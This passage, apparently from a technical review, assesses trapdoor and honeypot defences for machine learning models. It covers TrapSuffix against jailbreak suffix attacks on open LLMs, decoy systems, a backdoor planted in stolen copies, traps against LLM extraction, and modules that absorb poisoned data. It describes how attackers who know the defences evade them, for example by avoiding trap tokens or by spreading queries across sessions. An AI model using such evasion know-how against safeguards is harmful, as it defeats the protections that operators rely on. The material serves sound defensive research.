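Training then only raises the attacker's loss on random suffixes. Once the trap suffix has its margin, $L_2$ also raises the loss on the trap suffix, until the margin is gone and the cycle starts again. The two terms may therefore mostly teach the model to resist suffixes in general. The constant 2, which Du and colleagues call a safety reference level, has no effect on training because it shifts the total without changing which weights minimise it.

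An experiment by Du and colleagues also suggests that the traps may not be what stops the attacks. They removed each of the four trap-related terms from the objective in turn, then every pair of them, and ran the same attack on 25 harmful questions each time. The attack never succeeded, even though removing terms cut the share of final suffixes containing trap tokens from 24% to between 0% and 12%. A useful control would be to train the model to refuse harmful questions with random suffixes, without any trap tokens, and see whether it resists the attack just as well.

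The best evidence that the model misleads attackers comes from AutoDAN, an attack that counts any response without a refusal as a success. On two of the models, every suffix that AutoDAN counted as successful produced a harmless answer, and on the third 96% did. An attacker who reads the answers would notice, but an automated search may not.

### What the reported success rates count

Du and colleagues used TrapSuffix to protect three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, and ran five suffix attacks against each with the 100 harmful questions of JailbreakBench, a public test set. They report that TrapSuffix cut average attack success to "below 0.01%" and traced 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, but both figures seem more favourable than the underlying data justify.

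Their results table gives an average of 0.01 as a fraction, or 1%, which is a hundred times the figure in the abstract. That average leaves out every jailbreak whose suffix contained a trap token, because they count a traced attack as a successful defence. Including those jailbreaks, the protected models gave a harmful answer in 124 of 1,500 attempts (100 questions for each of 15 combinations of model and attack). That is 8.3%, down from 53% without a defence.

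The tracing figure depends heavily on one attack, Transfer, which accounts for 91 of the 124 jailbreaks. All 91 contained trap tokens. For the other four attacks, the defence traced 18 of 33 jailbreaks, or 55%. Transfer still succeeded in about 30% of its 300 attempts, compared with 69% on the unprotected models.

The table compares TrapSuffix with some of the other defences Du and colleagues tested. The last row adds back the traced jailbreaks.

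| Defence | Average attack success | Added delay | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | – | – |
| Perplexity filter (rejects improbable text) | 36% | 0.09 s | 13.1 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 10% | 34.4 s | 1.8 GB |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 5% | 0.84 s | 13.3 GB |
| WildGuard, checking questions | 0% | 2.3 s | 28.9 GB |
| TrapSuffix, untraced jailbreaks only | 1% | almost none | 16 MB |
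| TrapSuffix, all jailbreaks | 8% | almost none | 16 MB |

WildGuard needs far more memory than TrapSuffix because it is a separate language model that screens questions. TrapSuffix adds almost no overhead, even if the 16 MB figure is too low (the three sets of added weights take up 24 MB on average).

The attacker gets the harmful answer in 1% of cases if the server blocks every prompt that contains a trap token, and in 8% if it only logs those prompts.

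Blocking would also affect honest users. Du and colleagues set the tracing threshold at the 80th percentile for ordinary instructions, which was zero, so a single trap token is enough to mark a prompt. For Vicuna, the 90th percentile was 0.01, so at least one ordinary text in ten contained a trap token. Programmers, for example, may well type "String" without a space before it. The paper doesn't report how often harmless prompts were marked by mistake; its "false positive rate" is the share of an attacker's apparent successes that were not real jailbreaks.

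The mark also gives little evidence of who is attacking. It suggests that someone optimised the suffix against a model with these traps, but Du and colleagues leave identifying the particular source model to future work.

Two features of the test make all these numbers uncertain. The harmful training questions also come from JailbreakBench, and the paper mentions no separate test set, so the models may have been tested on questions they had trained on. The automated judge, GPT-4o, scored answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak, even though a 4 meant that the answer contained explicitly prohibited or unsafe content.

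### The adaptive tests of TrapSuffix

Du and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker who know about the traps, and neither ever succeeded. The first avoids some or all of the trap tokens. The second knows all of them and searches for up to 4,000 steps instead of the usual 500.

These tests are weak evidence, because both used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) on the same model, Qwen. GCG succeeded on only 28% of questions even without a defence. A random search called JSAA succeeded on 94%, and was the only attack that still produced untraced jailbreaks on the protected Qwen model. An adaptive version of JSAA would have been a much harder test.

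The first test also used only 25 questions. An attack with a true success rate of 11% would fail on all 25 about once in 20 tests. In the experiment with missing loss terms, GCG succeeded on four of 25 questions without any defence, so the defence had little room to show an effect.

In the longer searches, the attacker's average loss was still falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000. Du and colleagues interpret the slow progress as a sign that the search is caught in a rugged landscape. That may be right, but we don't know how far the loss would fall with more steps. The attacker's goal also stayed the same in both tests, which changed only the permitted tokens or the length of the search, whereas the attacks that broke the image defence changed the goal.

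An attacker who knew every trap token could easily avoid them. None appeared in the final suffixes, so tracing stopped working and the only protection left was the model's resistance. When the attacker knew 80% of the tokens, a quarter of the suffixes still contained one. When the attacker avoided a fifth of the tokens, 64% of suffixes contained trap tokens, well above the 24% in the experiment with missing loss terms. This difference, which the paper does not explain, suggests that the share varies a good deal between runs.

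Attackers could also develop suffixes on the original model, which is public. In Du and colleagues' test, which used only the Transfer attack, suffixes from the original models never succeeded on the protected ones. The trap tokens cannot explain this result, since nothing had drawn those searches towards them. As with images, retraining may have changed the model enough to make the attack fail.

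No outside team appears to have published an evaluation of TrapSuffix. Until one does, the results support at most the claim that this kind of fine-tuning makes several standard suffix attacks much less effective on small models.

### Effects on normal use

Du and colleagues measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests and described the changes in scores as marginal. Most were, but Qwen fell from 82.6% to 78.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and Vicuna fell from 54.6% to 50.4% on MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. Other scores rose, including Vicuna's on ARC, which went from 8.8% to 26.2%. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so the original score probably reflects a problem with the answer format.

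Protecting a model can also make attacks prepared on it more effective against other models. Suffixes made on the original Qwen model fooled another open model, Yi-1.5-9B, 25% of the time, while those made on the protected version fooled it 51% of the time. For LLaMA and Vicuna, suffixes made on the protected versions fooled Yi less often than those made on the originals.

TrapSuffix covers only attacks that search for a suffix step by step. Someone who persuades the model with an ordinary-looking story or a long conversation doesn't run such a search, so nothing leads them to a trap token.

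### Decoys without a planted weakness

Some defences described as honeypots for language models deceive the attacker in conversation or send the request elsewhere, without planting a weakness for a gradient search to find. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four language-model agents with different instructions to delay suspicious users, give them plausible but useless answers, record their methods and coordinate the response. On 100 conversations that gradually turned harmful, attackers succeeded 6% to 14% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 26% for the best of four other defences on each model. *HoneyRoute* uses a router to send suspected attacks to a decoy model. The router caught 91.8% of malicious requests, in a test with only 61 of them. The decoy gave the same answer as the real model on 92.9% of harmless requests, so a wrongly diverted user may still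 get a useful reply. Both systems have to recognise attackers before they can deceive them, whereas a trapdoor is supposed to make the attack recognisable.

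## Can the same idea stop model theft, poisoning and other attacks?

Trapdoors for images are one case of a more general plan, in which the defender plants something that an attacker will run into before finding a real weakness. The plan works only under four conditions:

- The planted weakness is easier to find than the natural ones.
- Normal use of the model stays intact.
- The defender can recognise what the attacker has picked up.
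- Attackers who know about the planted weakness still cannot easily avoid it.

The image trapdoor did well on the first three in its inventors' tests, but attackers who knew about it avoided it within hours. Attackers who knew TrapSuffix's trap tokens avoided those too. Researchers have since tried similar defences against people who copy a model, poison its training data, or use it to reconstruct private pictures. Some of these attackers are in a weaker position than someone altering a picture. A poisoner, for example, has to act before the network is finished.

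### Giving stolen copies a backdoor

Many companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights. In model theft, or model extraction, a customer trains a copy on the model's answers. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) protects image classifiers by altering the answers so that a copy trained on them responds to a secret trigger. The owner can later use the trigger to prove the theft.

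BadNets trains a model on pictures that carry a trigger and a false label, but a thief trains the copy on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore use a universal adversarial perturbation, which can work as a trigger without any planted examples. They adjust the service's answers so that copies will share a weakness to one pattern.

The owner replaces the last layer of the network $F$ with a new one, the honeypot layer, and leaves the other layers alone. Let $H(x)$ be the altered network's answer, $\Delta$ the trigger and $y_t$ the class it should produce. The owner also trains a small shadow model $F_s$ as a stand-in for the thief's copy. The new layer's weights $\theta_H$ then have to solve

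$$\min_{\theta_H}\;\; \ell(H(x), F(x)) + \ell(H(x+\Delta), y_t)$$

where the shadow model and the trigger solve two problems of their own:

$$\min_{F_s}\; \ell(F_s(x), H(x)), \qquad \min_{\Delta}\; \ell(F_s(x+\Delta), y_t)$$

The first line keeps the service's answers close to the original ones and links the trigger to $y_t$. The second line trains the shadow model to imitate the service and finds the trigger that works best on it. The problems are nested because any change to $H$ also changes the copy, and with it the best trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore go through three steps 30 times:

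1. Train the shadow model on the service's current answers to a sample of web pictures.
2. Improve the trigger by following the shadow model's gradient.
3. Retrain the honeypot layer with the improved trigger.

On 32×32-pixel images, the trigger completely replaces the pixels in a 6×6 square near the upper left corner, so it is more like a sticker than like the faint perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

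Wang and colleagues tested five theft methods, with 30,000 queries each, on networks trained on four datasets. The resulting copies classified 57% to 92% of pictures with the trigger as $y_t$. Among pictures from other classes, the range was 52% to 93%, compared with 2% or less in copies of unprotected networks. The trigger also worked 52% to 97% of the time on copies with a different design from the original.

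One of the five methods uses only the name of the winning class, not the probabilities. In the copies made this way, the trigger still worked on 79% to 92% of pictures, which is surprising because a class name carries much less information than the probabilities do. These copies were also the least accurate, so they may have been easier to fool.

HoneypotNet does not stop the theft. The copies were at most 4.7 percentage points less accurate than copies of unprotected networks, so the thief still gets a useful model. But the owner gains a way to detect the theft. If a suspected copy assigns more than, say, 10% of triggered pictures to $y_t$, it probably came from the protected service. Wang and colleagues also propose using the trigger to disrupt the copy, but the trigger affects only pictures that contain it. The thief's customers would notice nothing unless the owner could add it to their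 pictures.

The defence also makes the owner's service less secure. Customers use $H$, which is trained to output $y_t$ whenever the input contains the trigger, so anyone who discovered the trigger could attack the service by forcing that output. Wang and colleagues argue that the defence adds no risk to the original network, whose own layers stay the same, but this argument doesn't cover $H$.

A thief who expects a backdoor can take time to look for it in the stolen copy. Wang and colleagues tried one backdoor detector and one pruning method on a copied CIFAR-10 model. The detector could not tell pictures with the trigger from clean ones, and the trigger still worked after pruning. In a harder test, the thief would search the copy for small universal patterns and train it to ignore them. This training might not be easy, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns hard to train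 away.

### Wasting a thief's questions

Thieves who copy a language model pay for their questions, so they try to ask useful ones. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) considers a thief who picks out the names and concepts in each answer, then asks about the ones the copy is least certain of. The paper's defence, Knowledge Trap, leads this thief into a network of facts that are true but nearly useless.

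Each network covers one field and contains 1,500 concepts, such as humoral pathology, the old theory that bodily fluids govern health. The answer about each concept mentions three others from the same network, and no link leads back to useful material. To build each network, Dai and Dong had a language model propose over 4,000 concepts. They removed those that overlapped with the vocabulary of the test questions, then trained a small model on each remaining concept and kept only those that hardly improved it.

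When a customer looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of the decoy concepts to its normal answer. A thief who asks about that concept learns of three more, and so on. The defence plants nothing in the model's weights, so it is closer to a decoy server than to a trapdoor.

Dai and Dong protected GPT-4.1, then trained copies of it from LLaMA-3.1-8B, using 500 questions for each copy. Average agreement between the copy and the original over five tests in medicine, finance and law fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. It fell most on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 62.3% to 54.1%.

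About three quarters of the thief's questions on MedQA went to decoys, so a loss of eight points is modest. Either the copy learned nearly as much from the remaining 120 or so questions as it would have from 500, or it already agreed with GPT-4.1 on many answers before the theft. The results don't include the copy's agreement before training, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is wrong. If each question after detection goes to a decoy with probability at least $p$, the expected share of decoy questions is at least $p$, which is $3/13 \approx 23\%$ in the paper's example. Dai and Dong instead give the bound as $1 - (1-p)^{20} \approx 99.5\%$, which is the probability that at least one of 20 questions goes to a decoy. Their observed share of 90.5% is below this supposed lower bound, and they explain this by calling the bound conservative.

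The description of the detector raises a more serious problem. It scores the question at step $t$ as

$$s_t = 0.20 + 0.15\,a + 0.15\,k + \min\!\Big(0.35,\; 0.7\,\frac{t+1}{500}\Big)$$

Here $a$ is 1 for questions of at least eight tokens, and $k$ is 1 for questions with words such as "define" or "explain". The alarm goes off when the score exceeds 0.6. Even if both $a$ and $k$ are 1, a customer's score cannot pass 0.6 before about the 71st question, yet Dai and Dong report detection at the fifth. They also report an average score of 0.86 for attackers, although the formula cannot produce more than 0.85. Either the formula or the results must contain an error.

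The evidence on honest users has a similar weakness. The detector flagged none of 8,242 harmless questions, but a question asked on its own scores at most about 0.50, which is too low to be flagged. A student who asks 100 long questions beginning with "explain" could reach 0.64. A false alarm would at least do little harm, since the student would get the normal answer with one irrelevant sentence added.

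Thieves can also avoid the decoys easily. When they spread the 500 questions over 20 sessions, the drop in agreement on MedQA shrank to 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.4). When they asked questions like ordinary users' and ignored the concepts mentioned in the answers, the drop was 0.9 points (standard deviation 1.1). Neither drop is clearly different from zero. Counting suspicious questions per account instead of per session might help against the first method, but not the second.

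### Letting a side module absorb the poison

In data poisoning, the attacker plants the backdoor and the defender wants to keep it out of the finished model. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) protects text classifiers by adding a small extra classifier that learns the backdoor in place of the main one. The defender removes the extra classifier after training.

Tang and colleagues first trained small classifiers on the activations of different layers of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, using film reviews of which 5% contained a backdoor trigger. Classifiers using the lower layers, which mostly represent words and phrases, could recognise the trigger but not judge whether a review was positive. The researchers therefore attach the honeypot to the first layer, where the backdoor is easy to learn and the real task is hard.

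They also give the honeypot a loss that favours easy examples. If $p$ is the probability that it assigns to an example's label, the loss is

$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad q = 0.5$$

This loss has the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $p^{\,q}$, where $p$ is the probability the honeypot assigns to the example's given label. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p = 0.81$ keeps 90% of its usual influence on training, while one with $p = 0.04$ keeps 20%. Training therefore concentrates on the examples the honeypot learns first, which are mostly the poisoned ones.

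The main classifier learns from an example only if

$$\frac{\ell_H(x)}{\bar{\ell}_T(x)} > 0.1$$

where $\ell_H$ is the honeypot's ordinary loss and $\bar{\ell}_T$ is the main classifier's recent average loss. Suppose the main classifier has an average loss of 0.7. A poisoned review on which the honeypot has a loss of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.03, so the main classifier skips it. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.86 and stays in.

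The table shows how often four kinds of trigger still worked on RoBERTa after training on poisoned film reviews. Moderate fitting, the best of five earlier defences, limits how thoroughly the model can learn its training data.

| Trigger | No defence | Moderate fitting | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless word | 100% | 16% | 7% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 52% | 8% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 61% | 21% |
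| Fixed sentence structure | 100% | 59% | 23% |

Accuracy on clean reviews fell by one to two percentage points. The defence did about as well as possible against the meaningless word, because a classifier that is 94% accurate would mislabel roughly 6% of triggered reviews anyway. The two subtler triggers succeeded more often than that, although rewriting a review may also cause ordinary classification errors.

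The cut-off of 0.1 has to be chosen carefully. At 0.05, enough poison got through for the word trigger to work on 35% of these reviews and 46% of those in another dataset. At 0.4, the main classifier skipped so many clean reviews that its accuracy on the first dataset fell from 94% to 84%. An owner can notice the accuracy lost when the cut-off is too high, but a cut-off that is too low would be hard to spot because the owner cannot measure how well an unknown trigger works.

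Tang and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to make the poison harder to learn by using fewer poisoned examples, giving half of them correct labels, or showing only part of the trigger during training. These attacks succeeded 8% to 18% of the time, and all three combined succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 91% without the defence. The attackers used techniques from earlier work and did not optimise their poison against the honeypot.

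### Decoy shortcuts for networks trained from scratch

RoBERTa has already learned a great deal about language before it is trained on poisoned data. An image classifier that starts from random weights learns the poison and the real task together, so the two are harder to separate. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhu and colleagues (not the team behind AI-Guardian) found that a small side branch learned backdoors early, and they based a defence on it. The branch runs alongside the main network during training, and the owner deletes it afterwards.

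The branch does not hold on to the backdoor by itself. When Zhu and colleagues trained both paths together without further measures, five backdoor attacks still worked on the main network 91% of the time on average. The main network eventually learned the trigger too. They therefore added four terms to the training loss:

- One pushes the two paths to produce different internal features.
- Another pushes them to give different predictions.
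- A third keeps each path away from what the other had learned in the previous pass through the data.
- The last keeps the branch close to what it had itself learned in that pass.

With all four terms, the average success rate fell to 0.5%. Leaving out any one of them raised it to between 30% and 89%.

The side branch also learns to recognise some clean pictures, which the main network must still learn. Training therefore combines the two predictions and gives more weight to the less certain one. If the main network's uncertainty (its entropy) is 0.6 and the branch's is 0.2, the main network gets a weight of $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$, so training still pushes it to learn pictures that the branch already recognises. With fixed equal weights, the main network still didn't learn the backdoor, but accuracy fell to 82%, compared with 90% under this rule.

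The method also worked on larger problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 96% to 0.01%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet pictures, 10% of them poisoned, attack success fell from 97% to 0.08% with no loss of accuracy. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 27% longer than usual.

In two further tests, the attacker knew about the defence and had a practice network. The first attack made the poisoned pictures slow to learn, and the second made them hard for the side branch specifically to learn. Both changed each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 8$. They planted working backdoors more than 99% of the time in undefended networks, but at most 0.01% of the time in defended ones. Zhu and colleagues explain that the triggers were suited to the practice network and lost these properties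 when the owner started training from new random weights.

### Leading reconstruction attacks to the wrong face

A trained network can also reveal something about its training data. In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct what a class looks like, such as the face of one person a face-recognition network can identify. Modern attacks use an image generator trained on public photographs to search for a realistic face that the network confidently assigns to that person. In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen (2024) plant trapdoors so that this search finds a face with a hidden trigger instead of the person's real features.

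Liu and Chen tested the original trapdoors of Shan and colleagues and found that these did not protect against model inversion, probably because an image generator trained on real faces rarely produces squares of noise like these trapdoors. The new trapdoors therefore have to look natural as well as influence the network. Liu and Chen blend a faint pattern into the whole picture, using a different pattern for each person, and train with nearly the same loss as the all-label trapdoors. They also change the pictures randomly during training, for example by shifting them, so that the network learns to recognise the patterns under different conditions. A second network learns to distinguish pictures with a trapdoor from ordinary ones, and Liu and Chen adjust the patterns until they fool it while still producing the intended class.

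A theorem describes the balance between the two requirements. An inversion attack looks for pictures $x$ that are likely given the class $y$, and by Bayes' rule

$$\ln p(x \mid y) = \ln p(y \mid x) + \ln p(x) - \ln p(y)$$

A trapdoor can raise the first term on the right, which measures the network's confidence, but it may lower the second, which measures how natural the picture is. If the average gain in confidence over genuine pictures is at least $a$ and the loss of naturalness is at most $d$, pictures with trapdoors score at least $a - d$ higher on average. Raising the network's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gives $a = \ln(0.99/0.90) \approx 0.095$, so even a small loss of naturalness could cancel the advantage. The theorem compares average scores and does not cover where an attack's search ends, so, as Liu and Chen point out, it doesn't guarantee that attacks will be misled.

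The Trap-MID experiments used face-recognition networks trained on photographs of 1,000 celebrities. A separately trained classifier judged whether each face an attack reconstructed resembled the right person, so guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. Against Trap-MID, an early attack called GMI succeeded 0.24% of the time and a stronger one, KED-MI, 9.24%. The protected network was 81.37% accurate. Versions of Trap-MID that left out parts of the method protected far less well against the stronger attacks.

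The owner doesn't need to detect anything, because the attacker works in private and ends up with the wrong face. But that face may contain a working trigger, in which case the attacker could use the face to pass as the person at a face-recognition gate. An owner worried about impersonation as well as privacy would still need a detector.

### Are these traps harder to avoid?

The table compares the five defences on the four conditions.

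| Defence | Easier to find than natural weaknesses? | Normal use intact? | Recognisable to the owner? | Hard to avoid for attackers who know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoneypotNet | Most copies pick it up | Mostly, but the service also learns the trigger | Yes, with the secret trigger | One detector and one pruning method failed |
| Knowledge Trap | Only for thieves who follow up concepts in the answers | Probably, but the test was too easy | Uncertain, because the formula and results conflict | No |
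| Honeypot module | Yes, in the lower layers | Loses 1–2 points of accuracy | Yes, if the cut-off is right | Partly: up to 25% of attacks succeeded |
| Decoy shortcut | Early in training; later only with the extra loss terms | Loses about 1 point or less in most tests | Not needed, as the owner deletes the branch | Yes, in two tests |
| Trap-MID | Yes, if the pattern looks natural | Makes impersonation easier | Not needed | Probably the least protected by the attacker's situation |

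Poisoners seem to have the most trouble avoiding a trap. Someone altering a picture can try thousands of versions on the real network and submit the one that works. A poisoner has to release the data before the owner trains the network, so they can't test it there first. Practising on a similar network helps only if the results carry over, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests they did not.

This advantage depends on the backdoor being simpler than the real task. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of hats on cats shows that a trigger can be an ordinary object that varies as much as anything else in the pictures. A side branch might fail to absorb such a trigger, or might absorb useful knowledge along with it. Zhu and colleagues leave more complex triggers to future work. They also exclude attackers who control training and could therefore adjust the poison as the network learns. As with the first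 image trapdoors, the encouraging results come from the defence's inventors.

A thief has more freedom than a poisoner because the thief owns the copy and can retrain it as often as necessary. With HoneypotNet, however, the thief doesn't know the trigger and can't easily tell whether retraining has removed the backdoor. Checking the copy's accuracy wouldn't help, since a copy with a backdoor is about as accurate as one without. Knowledge Trap lacks this advantage because its decoys appear in the answers, where the thief can ignore them.

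Attackers who reconstruct faces are the most similar to those who broke the image trapdoor. They have the network's weights and can follow its gradients, so they could add a penalty for anything that looks like a trigger and search again. But they have no photograph of the unknown person to check the result against, whereas someone who alters a stop sign can see whether the network now classifies it as a speed limit sign.
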